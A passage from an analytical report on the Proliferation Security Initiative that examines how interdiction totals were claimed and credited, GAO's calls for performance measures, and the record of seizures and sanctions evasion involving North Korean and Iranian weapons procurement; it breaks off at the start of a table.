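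Dunne had also proposed a voluntary peer review, in which members would assess one another's capabilities, but the 2023 statement only encourages states to share or copy good practices. In its 2012 reply to GAO, the State Department said it was "imperative" that the PSI not "grade" its members, because they differ so much in capacity. Avoiding grades protects poor states from embarrassment, but it also protects rich states that do little.

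Direct requests probably put more pressure on governments than any of these programmes. When an ally asks about a particular container, the government has to answer, and a refusal may harm a relationship it values. But this pressure works best on states that want good relations with the country asking. The requests are also usually private, so a government that refuses risks little embarrassment in front of other members.

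### Did the low demands pay off?

The initiative's defenders can point to its growth from 11 states to 116. Many of them would have failed even a modest test of their laws or customs services. Dunne met officials from non-endorsing states who were reluctant to join because they thought they lacked the capabilities, and a formal entry requirement would presumably have put off more. A state that joins without the means to act can still name a contact point, attend an exercise and get help with its laws. The low demands also suited governments that endorsed mainly to please Washington. A binding commitment might have kept some open registries out, and smugglers could then have used their flags with less risk.

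Critics argue that endorsement requires so little of governments that it barely changes what they do. A few states host most of the exercises, and about 40 endorsers didn't join the 2023 statement. In the model, the lax port's endorsement makes no difference if the port still catches 2%. Counting members would hide this, because the lax port would count as much as the strict ones.

Easy entry probably brought in more states, as its defenders argue. Some of the evidence against them is weaker than it looks, because small states can't be expected to host naval exercises, and a customs service that answers one request quickly may contribute more than a navy that joins exercises every year. Members keep most interdictions secret, so it is hard to know how often the less visible members help.

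Small states' lack of means doesn't explain inactivity within the experts group, because most of its members are wealthy. They also chose to join a body for the most active participants, yet few supplied ideas or materials when asked to for the Critical Capabilities and Practices programme. Dunne recommends that every member provide experts, materials or funding, and that the group admit only states that are already active. Endorsing the initiative would remain as easy as it is now. Applying the rules to existing members would be harder, because the group decides by consensus and the inactive members would have to agree.

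## How interdictions are counted and credited

American officials gave three public totals for interdictions in the initiative's early years. The Congressional Research Service's 2018 overview lists no totals after July 2006. American officials made only looser claims after that, and other governments have said even less.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2005 | Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state | 11 "successful efforts" | The previous nine months |
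| 23 June 2006 | Robert Joseph, under secretary of state for arms control | "Roughly two dozen separate occasions" on which partners worked together to prevent transfers | April 2005 to April 2006 |
| 18 July 2006 | Joseph | A "key role" in interdicting "more than 30 shipments" | Not stated |
| 28 May 2008 | Joseph, by then out of government, and Brendan Melley, a former White House official | "Dozens of interdictions" | Not stated |

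The totals came with few details. Rice (2005), in *Remarks on the Second Anniversary of the Proliferation Security Initiative*, credited the 11 efforts to the United States and ten unnamed partners. She said PSI cooperation had stopped missile-related goods bound for Iran and other countries, and had prevented a missile programme in "another region" from getting equipment to make propellant.

Rice's 11 and Joseph's two dozen add up to about 35, and the periods they cover overlap by about two months, so "more than 30" is a plausible total for September 2004 to April 2006. But that leaves almost no interdictions for the initiative's first 15 months, when governments intercepted the BBC China. Either members stopped very few shipments in that time or the officials were counting different things.

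The claims also changed in the retelling. Rice's "efforts" became "interdictions" a week later in a Congressional Research Service report (2005). *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Valencia 2007), a critical assessment for Arms Control Today, treats the 11 as the total since the initiative began, although Rice was describing only nine months.

### Why the totals stopped

The government doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it stopped giving totals, but secrecy is part of the reason. According to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*, Joseph argued in Warsaw in 2006 that discreet action gives traffickers less insight into how to avoid detection. That is a good reason to withhold the name of a port or the source of a tip, but a weaker one to withhold a total, and Joseph himself gave a total that same day.

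At a briefing in June 2008, officials also played down the number of interdictions and said the initiative's value lay in its members' growing capabilities, according to Boese in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*. They admitted that they didn't know of every operation, because members kept some secret from one another. Any American total would therefore be incomplete.

Officials probably found that the totals led to questions they couldn't or wouldn't answer. When reporters asked for proof of success in May 2008, a senior arms control official offered little, according to AFP's *Washington touts success of non-proliferation initiative* (2008). Nextgov's *U.S. Aims to Strengthen WMD Interdiction Program at Warsaw Meeting* (2013) still used Joseph's figure seven years after he gave it, because there was no newer one to quote.

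### What the totals leave out

Nobody has published a rule for deciding which interdictions belong to the PSI, and American officials have given incompatible answers. In June 2005 Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, said it was impossible to tell whether a given operation was a PSI one, but that he would regard any success involving the participating countries as a success for the initiative. At the 2008 briefing, an official defined a PSI success as when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination", which would include even a shipment that a non-member stopped alone. In 2012, officials told GAO that interdictions "are not performed as part of PSI" because the initiative only builds the capacity for them, which would make the total zero.

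The unit being counted is also unclear. In two of the five cases that officials described in 2008, the goods never left the supplier's territory, so "shipment" describes them only loosely. If a seller resent goods that had been stopped and returned, and another port stopped them, the total would rise by two although only one purchase had failed.

Even with a clear definition, a total wouldn't show what the initiative had added. The United States, Germany and others were stopping such cargo before 2003. An American official involved in the PSI told Arms Control Today in 2006 that "we have been doing interdictions for a long time" and that the initiative was a better way of doing them. Testing that claim would require the number of interdictions before the initiative, which the government didn't supply. The Congressional Research Service raised this problem within days of Rice's speech, and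 added that a rise in interdictions might reflect more trafficking. It later named better intelligence as another possible cause.

It is hard to judge what would have happened in the 2008 cases without the PSI. Boese notes that four of the five transactions appeared to break national export controls or Security Council resolutions, and he calls it "unknowable" whether states would have worked together against them anyway. In the case of the coolers for Iran, allies could also have passed on a warning and refused an export licence in 2002, before the PSI existed. The PSI may have made the European government answer faster or take the warning more seriously, but the published account contains no evidence of either.

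The totals also omit the shipments that got through, so they don't show what share of the trade governments stopped. Thirty seizures would be half the trade if there were 60 shipments, but only 1% if there were 3,000. A weapons programme might need ten different parts, each shipped separately. If governments stop half of all shipments, and the chances of interception are independent, there is about a 0.1% chance that all ten parts arrive at the first attempt. If governments stop 1%, the chance is about 90%, and the initiative would hardly hinder the buyer.

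A lower count can be a sign of success. Suppose the 30 seizures out of 60 deter some smugglers, so that only 20 shipments set out the next year and governments stop 12. The count falls from 30 to 12, but the share stopped rises from 50% to 60%, and deliveries drop from 30 to eight. Officials similarly told GAO that a change in the count could reflect better interdiction, more trafficking or a failure to deter it.

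At a House subcommittee hearing nine days after Rice's speech, one lawmaker said he would give the initiative only a partial grade because nobody knew what it was missing. Valencia compared its 30 interdictions in three years with a Stanford database's estimate of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year, and suggested that the result might be poor. On those figures, members would have stopped about 15%. But the comparison is weak, because four of the five cases from 2008 involved goods for missiles, which a count of nuclear incidents would presumably leave out. A database also includes only incidents that somebody noticed. By contrast, Denmark's ambassador to Washington claimed in 2005 that missile shipments had "fallen significantly" since the PSI began, but neither that claim nor Valencia's comparison establishes how much got through.

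### Who gets credit for the BBC China

The dispute over the BBC China, the ship diverted to Italy with centrifuge parts for Libya, mattered more than a dispute over one case normally would. The interdiction was the only specific success the Bush administration would discuss in the initiative's first two years, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative in Perspective*.

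Officials repeatedly credited the initiative with the seizure. In February 2004 Rice, then national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. That September John Bolton, Joseph's predecessor, said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. As late as 27 May 2005 Rice called the operation a very important success of the PSI, though she wrongly said the cargo came from North Korea.

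Boese reported in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (2005) that two people with knowledge of the operation denied it was part of the PSI. John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation when it took place, said it was "separate" from the PSI and grew out of earlier efforts to uncover the Khan network. A foreign official said governments had carried it out "in the spirit of PSI", but that it was not a PSI operation.

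Rice then softened the claim, saying in her anniversary speech only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained that other efforts against Libya and Khan had contributed, so the department didn't want to credit the PSI alone. Rademaker said three days later that he was "mystified by this bizarre measure of success", meaning the practice of judging the initiative by its number of operations. His criticism was reasonable, but Rice had given such a number herself that week.

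That August, an opinion piece under Rice's name dropped the more careful wording and again called the interdiction "an early success of the PSI", as Arms Control Wonk's *Did You Get That Memo?* (2005) pointed out. In 2006, when Joseph claimed that more than 30 shipments had been stopped, he singled out the BBC China as his example.

Wolf's account of how the operation began is more convincing. He was in office at the time and had no obvious wish to belittle the initiative, which he called "very important" if members made it work. The effort to track Khan's network also predated the Statement of Interdiction Principles, which was then only a month old. The new commitment may still have helped Germany agree quickly, as a German official later suggested, but this is uncertain because Germany had stopped such cargo before the PSI existed.

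### GAO's requests for indicators

GAO asked American agencies three times to measure what their PSI work achieved. It first recommended performance indicators in a classified report in 2006, and Congress supported the idea in a law the next year. In 2008 GAO found that none of the agencies had established any. In 2012 it found that four agencies (the Defense Department, the State Department, the FBI and Customs and Border Protection) still had no indicators that could systematically track progress.

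The indicators the agencies did have mostly measured activity. The FBI's was taking part in PSI events, including at least one exercise a year. The State Department's was "An Effective Global Network Countering WMD Proliferation-Related Trafficking", but its measures changed from year to year. For example, the department missed its target of 100 endorsing states in fiscal year 2009 and then set no target for the next two years. The customs agency had last updated its plan in June 2006.

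GAO proposed a "logic model", which sets out each step between spending money and the result the programme is meant to produce. For a workshop on gaps in the law, the steps could be:

1. The agency records what it spent.
2. It counts the officials it trained.
3. It asks them what they learned about strengthening their legal powers.
4. It later checks whether their governments adopted new policies that make interdictions easier.

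Agencies would also describe benefits they couldn't quantify, and other programmes that might have caused the same change. The model would show which step failed, for instance if officials learned a good deal and their government then did nothing, though it wouldn't prove that the workshop changed the law.

The State Department rejected the recommendation. It objected to grading members and argued that the initiative "does not lend itself to compiling collective data" on results. It preferred to cite the numbers of endorsing states, exercises and boarding agreements. But State and Defense officials had told GAO that the number of new endorsements could be misleading, because agencies sometimes focus on a few strategically important countries instead of those easiest to recruit.

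The department was right that many of the available numbers are misleading. Its objection to grading members is less persuasive, because GAO had asked it to assess the results of American activities. It could check whether a workshop led to a new customs law without publishing a ranking of members.

The Defense Department partly agreed with GAO and later adopted the Critical Capabilities and Practices programme as an interim framework. The State Department also offered that programme as its framework, but still said performance measures were impossible. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because it had asked for measures only "where possible" and the State Department had considered them. In 2015 Congress ended the requirement for annual PSI reports, so the main regular account of American activities ended too.

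### What better evidence would look like

Dunne proposes measuring how well the initiative improves states' ability to interdict when called on, which is a better test than counting seizures. Some of that improvement is visible in national law, such as when a state that could not detain goods in transit when it endorsed the Statement can do so five years later. But Resolution 1540 requires every state to control transit, so that state should be compared with similar states that stayed outside the PSI. It also matters whether customs officers have ever used the new power.

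Response times would show whether a government acts when it matters. Members could record how long each request took to reach the right official and how long the decision took, then publish only the median times and the share of requests refused, which would reveal very little about any one case. The boarding agreements already set limits of two or four hours, which could serve as a benchmark, but in 2006 an American official wouldn't say whether anyone had used the agreements to intercept weapons cargo. Members could also time responses in exercises, though people usually respond faster when they expect a request.

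The most direct evidence would come from the buyers. Rice said the initiative had made trafficking "increasingly difficult and costly", and Wolf said it "raises the price" and "narrows the lanes". Investigators could test these claims against court files, seized invoices and front companies' records. If a buyer who once paid the market price for a pump now pays three times as much and waits an extra year, procurement has become harder, even if no one has seized a pump. Export controls and financial sanctions could have the same effect, so investigators would need to find out what the extra money paid for. Interdiction would be a more likely cause if the money went on avoiding a member's port than if it went on disguising a bank transfer.

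Abandoned routes are also useful evidence, because a count of seizures would miss them. In 2009, former officials found that smugglers were avoiding members' ports and flags. The size of the benefit depends on the replacement route. The weapons programme has lost something if its goods now travel by a slower ship, pass through more middlemen or don't arrive at all, but not if they go through a neighbouring port at the same price.

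None of these measures alone can isolate the PSI's effect. Seizing goods bound for North Korea or Iran proves that governments could stop that shipment. To credit the PSI, there must be some sign that it changed what those governments did, such as a request through a PSI contact, a law passed after endorsement or a faster response than before. Showing that the PSI slowed a weapons programme would also require evidence that the buyer couldn't replace the goods quickly.

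## The record against North Korean shipments

The public record on North Korean cargoes is unusually full because the UN Security Council set up a Panel of Experts in 2009 to report on breaches of its sanctions against the country. The Panel published 20 reports before it closed in 2024, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which 11 states set up to continue the Panel's work. The Panel looked for breaches of UN sanctions whether or not a seizure involved the PSI, so the initiative's part in most cases has to be inferred.

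North Korea sells weapons abroad to earn money, and it buys fuel and parts for its own weapons programmes. Interdiction is more likely to stop the sales than the purchases. Rockets and tank parts are bulky and travel a long way to customers in the Middle East and Africa, and it has been illegal for any state to buy them from North Korea since 2009. The parts North Korea buys are often small civilian goods, and many travel only from China.

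### Six cases, 2009 to 2019

**Kang Nam 1.** The first test of Resolution 1874 came within days of its adoption by the UN Security Council on 12 June 2009. The Kang Nam 1, a North Korean freighter, set out, apparently for Myanmar, and a US destroyer followed it because American officials suspected that it was carrying arms. Under the resolution, the Americans still needed North Korea's consent to search the ship because it sailed under the North Korean flag. The ship turned back before it reached Myanmar and took its cargo home, so nobody outside North Korea learned what was aboard. The PSI may have helped a little, since Singapore, a member, was an obvious place to refuel on the way.

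Governments did seize cargo later that year. In its first report, the UN Panel of Experts (2010) counted four cases of arms exports that states had reported since Resolution 1874. In one, the United Arab Emirates seized containers of arms bound for Iran. In another, South Africa, which has never endorsed the PSI, found tank parts on their way to the Republic of Congo.

The best known of the four involved an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane from Pyongyang, which Thai authorities impounded during a technical stop in Bangkok on 12 December 2009, according to the Belgian research group IPIS (2010). The plane held about 35 tonnes of weapons, including rockets and portable anti-aircraft missiles, and its papers indicated that it was bound for Iran. Thailand had full authority over a civil aircraft on its own soil, and the resolution obliged it to seize banned goods. Thailand reportedly acted on an American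 tip, almost three years before it joined the PSI. It kept the weapons and released the crew.

After the seizure, investigators had the plane, its papers and its crew, but they still disagreed about who had arranged the flight. The Panel named three men. IPIS's *Ambushed in Bangkok?* argues that the facts don't support the Panel's case against them and that the Panel misread standard aviation practice.

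The PSI's role is clearest in the 2011 case of the M/V Light, which ended without a search. The Light was a cargo ship with a North Korean crew and a Belizean flag, and American officials suspected it was taking missile technology to Myanmar. Belize is a PSI member and had signed a boarding agreement with the United States in 2005. According to a press account in North Korean Economy Watch's *Archive for the 'UN Security Council' Category*, Belize gave permission for an inspection. The American destroyer McCampbell caught up with the ship south of Shanghai on 26 May and asked to board, but the crew refused four times.

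As with the Kang Nam 1, the White House was unwilling to board the Light by force in international waters. The United States had the flag state's permission in 2011 but not in 2009, yet both ships turned back to North Korea. This suggests that the warship and the publicity were mainly responsible. Belize's consent removed the crew's best legal excuse, but the crew could still refuse to stop. In both cases North Korea probably lost a delivery, though it kept the goods and could try again by another route.

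In July 2013 Panama stopped the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang* as it approached the Panama Canal from Cuba. Panamanian officials said they suspected drugs, which gave them a legal ground to board. Under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar they found about 240 tonnes of Cuban weapons, including two MiG-21 fighters and parts of anti-aircraft missile systems. Cuba said it was sending old equipment to North Korea for repair and return. The Panel found that the shipment still broke the sanctions.

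Panama kept the arms and released the ship in early 2014 after its owners paid a fine of about $700,000. Panama belongs to the PSI, but it did not need its boarding agreement with the United States because the ship was North Korean and already within reach of Panama's police. PSI exercises around the canal may have better prepared its officers for such a search, but there is no direct evidence.

**Jie Shun.** In August 2016, after a warning from the United States, Egypt stopped the Jie Shun, a Cambodian-flagged ship with a North Korean crew, on its way to the Suez Canal. The ship was carrying about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a load of iron ore. The Panel called this the largest seizure of ammunition in the history of the sanctions on North Korea, and Egypt destroyed the grenades. Resolution 2270, adopted five months before the seizure, already required Egypt to inspect any North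 Korean cargo on its territory.

Egypt has never endorsed the PSI's Statement of Interdiction Principles, but it evidently gave weight to a US warning. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the customer was Egyptian and that the grenades were worth about $23 million. If that is right, Egypt seized an order placed by its own arms industry after a warning from the United States, which gives it a great deal of military aid.

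**Wise Honest.** The last case involved coal. The Security Council had banned North Korea's coal exports in 2017 to cut the country's income. In April 2018 Indonesia, another state outside the PSI, detained the Wise Honest with about 25,000 tonnes of coal aboard. The United States argued in an American court that payments for the voyage and the ship's upkeep had passed through American banks in breach of US sanctions. It took possession of the ship in 2019 and later sold it. The coal left Indonesia on another vessel.

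Coal isn't a weapon or a related material, so the case falls outside the Statement of Interdiction Principles. But North Korea lost one of its largest cargo ships, which was a heavier loss than a single load of cargo. The Chong Chon Gang, by contrast, went back to its owners.

In all four cases in which a government seized the cargo or the ship, it acted on its own territory or in its own waters. Three of the four governments were outside the PSI when they acted, but all were bound by a UN resolution. In at least two cases, the government had also reportedly received American intelligence. The PSI could have strengthened the habits and contacts behind such cooperation, but these seizures would look much the same if it hadn't existed.

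The resolutions are also weak because governments differ in how seriously they take them. Some states, including some PSI members, have never reported to the UN on how they carry out its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association. In May 2018, the initiative's members issued a joint statement supporting the latest resolutions on North Korea and calling on states to enforce them, the Congressional Research Service notes. Such a statement may prompt some governments to act, but states that ignore binding resolutions have little reason to follow a voluntary call to enforce them.

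### The parts that kept arriving

North Korea needs fewer imports for its nuclear weapons than most countries would. It mines uranium, enriches it, and produces plutonium in its own reactor at Yongbyon, so the most important materials never cross a border. It still buys machine tools, electronics and special metals abroad. The UN Panel of Experts (2021) reported that North Korea was still seeking material and technology overseas for its nuclear and missile programmes, even though it had nearly closed its borders because of the coronavirus.

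Some of these purchases look harmless. In 2011 a Chinese company sold North Korea six heavy trucks, officially for hauling timber. North Korea turned them into launch vehicles for long-range missiles and put them in a military parade the next year. A customs officer at the port would have seen trucks that matched their export documents. Only someone who knew about the real use could have stopped the sale, and China's government was best placed to find out.

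Electronic parts are harder still to intercept. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined North Korean missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine in 2024. MSMT reports that the organisation found recently made foreign components, which North Korea had acquired through distributors in third countries. One missile carried a mark that probably meant it was built in 2024. So foreign electronics were ending up in North Korean missiles fairly soon after they were made.

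Controls have caused North Korea some difficulty. According to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis on a website devoted to North Korea, the Panel's final report described continued technical bottlenecks in the missile programme, although North Korea was also making more of the key materials and technology itself. Export controls could explain the bottlenecks just as well as interdiction. If North Korea keeps replacing imports with its own production, there will be fewer parts to intercept.

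### How the routes changed

North Korea depends on imported oil, and since 2018 the UN Security Council has capped its imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. Tankers get around the cap partly through ship-to-ship transfers, in which two ships meet at sea and pump the cargo from one to the other. This way the foreign tanker doesn't have to visit North Korea, and the North Korean tanker avoids foreign ports, where customs officers could detain it. Other tankers deliver directly to North Korean ports.

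The Panel found that North Korea had breached the cap every year since 2018. Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* reports that the Panel used evidence from 52 countries to estimate that nearly 800,000 barrels reached the port of Nampo in one eight-month period. According to 38 North, North Korean tankers had made 87 deliveries by the end of September 2023, which probably brought that year's imports to two or three times the annual limit. The range is wide because the estimates depend on how full each tanker was.

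Ships in this trade also change their names and flags. Each large ship has an identification number that should stay the same through such changes, but some tankers have broadcast another ship's number or switched off their tracking signal. North Korea has also bought more ships, so it can switch to another when one becomes too well known, though replacing ships costs money and a detained ship is a loss.

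Patrols can photograph a transfer at sea, but stopping it requires the flag state's consent or a coastal state that will act. Much of the traffic has passed through waters near China. One UN member gave the Panel a list of 37 ships seen making transfers, along with evidence of what it called the "repeated and routine presence" of sanctioned North Korean vessels in Chinese waters. According to Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping*, China answered that it was investigating and had no information to share. It also said that ships suspected of taking fuel to North Korea had not entered its ports since 2020. The claim about ports is consistent with the evidence, since ships can exchange cargo without entering a port.

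Small goods can go by air. The UN Panel of Experts' *Report of the Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2011) describes how North Korea reportedly sent certain dual-use items on regular passenger flights of its airline, Air Koryo, then transferred them to other scheduled flights for the rest of the journey. Because Air Koryo served few foreign airports, inspectors there could have caught much of this traffic. But most of its flights went to China and Russia, and customs officers elsewhere might see only that a parcel had come from a Chinese airport.

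Goods can also cross the land border with China by truck or train, so a buyer in Pyongyang who uses a trading firm just across the border never needs to use a PSI member's ports or ships under its flag.

### Russia becomes a customer

From September 2023 North Korea supplied arms to neighboring Russia, a much larger customer than any it had lost. One government in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team says North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods for the war against Ukraine by the spring of 2025. The team also reports shipments of at least 100 ballistic missiles, more than 200 vehicles and heavy guns, and as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024.

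The figure of nine million rounds comes from a single unnamed government and is an upper estimate. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses satellite images and shipping data, put deliveries of the two main calibres at 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The trade was very large by either estimate. Nine million rounds across the 49 shipments of 2024 would average about 184,000 per shipment, six times the number of grenades on the Jie Shun.

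The first deliveries went by rail across the two countries' short border. As demand grew, Russian-flagged ships carried most of the ammunition from the North Korean port of Rajin to ports in Russia's Far East. Missiles and their launchers went mainly by rail or on Russian military aircraft. Other governments have little chance to intervene on any of these routes, because the trains and aircraft need not stop in a third country and Russia is very unlikely to consent to a search of its ships.

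Russia also took part in the PSI until 2022 and voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea, but its earlier support did not stop the shipments once it wanted the shells. The coalition was designed to catch sellers and buyers who have to hide from the states along their route, whereas Russia was the buyer and controlled the route.

Other governments can still make the ships less useful. The monitoring team found that the four main vessels had no recorded insurance of the usual kind. Many had run with their tracking systems off for months, and many had no recorded inspection in three years. A PSI member could refuse to let such a ship into port or inspect it closely. But the ships don't need to stop at any member's port between Rajin and Russia, so this would mainly keep them from doing other work.

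Russia pays partly in kind. It has supplied air defence equipment, at least one Pantsir anti-aircraft vehicle, and oil. More than a dozen North Korean tankers called at a Russian terminal 43 times between March and October 2024 and took away over a million barrels, according to an analysis by the Open Source Centre and the BBC. States reported deliveries to the UN for that year totalling only about 60 per cent of the 500,000 barrels allowed. Russia has also passed back data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, a transfer that customs checks could not have stopped, and this has helped North Korea improve the missiles' guidance.

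### The end of the UN Panel

The Panel began to investigate the arms trade with Russia, and its last report, in March 2024, traced the containers in detail, including 300 from Rajin that the Russian ship Angara had unloaded at a Russian naval facility. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which ran out on 30 April. During the negotiations, according to 38 North, Russia and China had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire after a year. 38 North concludes that the Panel "witnessed too much and had to be silenced". The timing makes that easy to believe, though China and Russia had also argued for years that the sanctions harmed ordinary North Koreans.

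The sanctions remain legally binding, but the Council no longer has anyone to investigate breaches. By August 2026 its members still hadn't agreed on that year's chair for the sanctions committee, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

Eleven countries set up the monitoring team in October 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them belong to the PSI's Operational Experts Group. The team is therefore closer to the PSI than to the Panel it replaced, since it is a voluntary group of allies that needs no outside permission to act and does not bind other countries.

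That makes it immune to a Russian veto, but also easier to dismiss. The Panel included Chinese and Russian experts, which made it harder for their governments to call its findings Western propaganda. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to feel that the new team lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate. The 11 governments still want the Panel back "in the same strength and structure", according to the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, published by the British foreign ministry.

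The team has issued three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered the arms trade with Russia. It recommends that governments publicise violations, tighten export controls and inspect North Korean cargo ships that call at their ports, but it doesn't propose stopping the Russian ships at sea.

The second report, in October 2025, covered theft and remote work. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, most of it in a single raid on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the year's total at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). It would have taken about 87 cargoes like the Jie Shun's to earn $2 billion. North Korea also uses cryptocurrency to trade in raw materials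 and weapons, which lets buyers and sellers avoid banks that might report them.

MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026), estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and that their government took 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Nearly all of them were in China and Russia, although every UN member was supposed to have sent such workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimates their number at between 35,600 and 101,280, a range so wide that it evidently has trouble getting information from inside China and Russia. Before publishing, the team gave 35 governments notice and a chance to reply.

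In late October 2026 the 11 states and the European Union issued another joint statement supporting the sanctions. North Korea called it a "strategic failure" and said that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear power, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Did interdiction make a difference?

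North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, three years after the PSI began, and its sixth in September 2017. It launched about 150 ballistic missiles between 2019 and April 2025. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and said the country was probably building another enrichment plant. If interdiction and sanctions were together meant to stop the programme, they failed.

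The case in their favour is that the programme would otherwise have been larger or faster. The Panel took roughly this view in 2013, when it judged that sanctions had probably delayed North Korea's timetable considerably and had cut off significant funding, in part through the ban on arms sales. A customer who has paid for rockets and watches Thailand confiscate them may also buy elsewhere next time, and a shipping company may refuse the next suspicious container. Even 38 North's pessimistic assessment, written by a former sanctions official, said that the Panel's reports had created "friction in the gears" and worried committed violators.

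But the Panel's own reports show that shipments still got through. In 2010 it found that North Korea had continued to supply missiles, components and technology to countries including Iran and Syria, The Washington Times (2010) reported. The UN Panel of Experts wrote in its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) that sanctions had "clearly not stopped" the nuclear programme. In 2014 it found North Korea "persisting with its arms trade". Some of the customers North Korea lost may have left for other reasons, such as American diplomatic pressure or the poor quality of old Soviet designs.

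Interdiction also came late. By 2003 North Korea already had a working reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and help with centrifuges from the Khan network. States have been required to seize its cargo only since 2009, and to inspect all of it only since 2016. By then the most useful years for stopping incoming equipment had passed, and even in those years much of it could have come through China or on government aircraft.

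The two views are easier to reconcile if arms sales are considered separately from the nuclear programme. Between 2009 and about 2017, interdiction probably did make North Korean arms harder to sell in the Middle East, Africa and Myanmar, because the goods had to pass through other countries' ports and airports, where governments sometimes intervened. It seems to have hindered the nuclear programme much less, because North Korea made the main materials at home and could buy what it lacked from a neighbour. North Korea has since replaced any income it lost with larger sums from stolen cryptocurrency and sales to Russia, which a coalition that searches ships can do very little to stop.

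## The record against Iranian procurement

Iran relied on foreign suppliers for its nuclear programme more than North Korea did. It made many centrifuge parts itself, but it imported special steel, valves for a reactor at Arak, and high-strength aluminium and carbon fibre for the rotors (the spinning tubes that enrich uranium). Most of these goods travelled as ordinary cargo through ports and airports in Europe, the Gulf and Asia, so governments had more chances to stop them.

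Much of the evidence comes from a second UN panel, which the Security Council set up in 2010 to monitor its sanctions on Iran. This Iran Panel examined seized goods and questioned governments and manufacturers. It produced five annual reports, the UN Panel of Experts' *Final Report* (2011) and four titled *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012, 2013, 2014 and 2015). Its evidence was incomplete because governments formally reported few of the interdictions it knew about.

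### The American claims of 2006

When Robert Joseph claimed more than 30 interdictions in July 2006, he also said that PSI cooperation had stopped exports to Iran's missile programme and heavy-water equipment for its nuclear programme, according to the Congressional Research Service. The heavy-water equipment was probably the coolers that a European government refused to license in 2005, the only heavy-water case among the five that officials described in 2008. The two other Iranian cases, the steel plates of November 2006 and the rocket-fuel chemical of April 2007, came after Joseph spoke, so he can't have been referring to them when he mentioned the missile programme.

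Losing the coolers didn't end Iran's work on heavy water, even if the PSI deserves credit for stopping them. In 2007 Iranian buyers began looking for valves for the Arak reactor, and they got most of the valves they sought.

### How Iran bought its goods

Modern Industries Technique Company, the Iranian firm responsible for the Arak reactor, needed 1,767 valves and sent the specifications to another Iranian company, Pentane Chemistry Industries. At first the buyers wanted all the valves from Germany. German export officials became suspicious, so an Iranian agent had some of the valves made in another country. The buyers also used front companies and false end-user certificates, the documents in which a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. The Iran Panel found that 1,163 valves, about two-thirds of the order, had reportedly reached Iran by 2011.

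German prosecutors later submitted a project document found among the network's belongings. In it, the reactor's planners listed the owner as "Chemical and petrochemical company". This was a clever disguise because Iran's large petrochemical industry buys similar valves.

A smaller case in Sweden began when two banks reported suspicious transactions in late 2010 and early 2011. A Swedish citizen of Iranian origin, who had no training in engineering equipment, had set up a company to buy goods for Iranian firms. When he tried to export 18 valves, the air waybill (the shipping document for air cargo) listed a recipient in a third country. After customs had received the details, someone changed the recipient's name and address to one in Iran. Swedish investigators seized the valves, searched the man's home and found blank end-user certificates. In one case the Iran Panel investigated, a procurement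 agent had a freight forwarder change waybills in this way more than two dozen times.

Goods often went through a trading hub first. Iran Watch's *U.N. Panel Reports "Drastic" Reduction in Reporting on Illicit Iranian Procurement* describes how "Dr. B" bought vacuum pumps, valves and flame detectors from Germany and elsewhere in 2012 and 2013. He had them sent to his own company in the United Arab Emirates and then on to eight front companies for a group in Iran's missile programme. Some of the eight were not on any government's blacklist or warning list, so a customs officer who looked them up might have found nothing.

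Officials in Bahrain seized about 40 spare parts for Fokker 27 aircraft. Their copy of the invoice showed that the parts were going to a company in Iran, but the invoice the sender supplied didn't mention Iran. An exporter may therefore not know it is selling to Iran, and only officials at the hub may see the whole route.

Many of the goods were also just outside the UN control lists, which use technical thresholds. A valve is listed, for example, only if it has a certain kind of seal and contains enough aluminium or nickel, but a nuclear plant also needs many plainer valves. In 2010 a Spanish company exported machine tools with one controlled rotating axis. The list covers only machines with two or more, but the company said a software change could give these machines three.

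In November 2012 a government stopped 670 Chinese inverters, devices that control the frequency of an electricity supply. The inverters ran at up to 400 hertz, while Iran's centrifuges needed about 1,000. Several experts told the Iran Panel that upgrading them to the higher frequency would not be difficult, but the manufacturer said it was impossible. While the ship was in port, a customs officer would have to judge whether the upgrade was possible.

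### What governments stopped

These are some of the best-documented cases of goods bound for Iran. In several of them, the Iran Panel withheld the name of the state that intercepted the goods.

| Goods | Place and date | Ground for acting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
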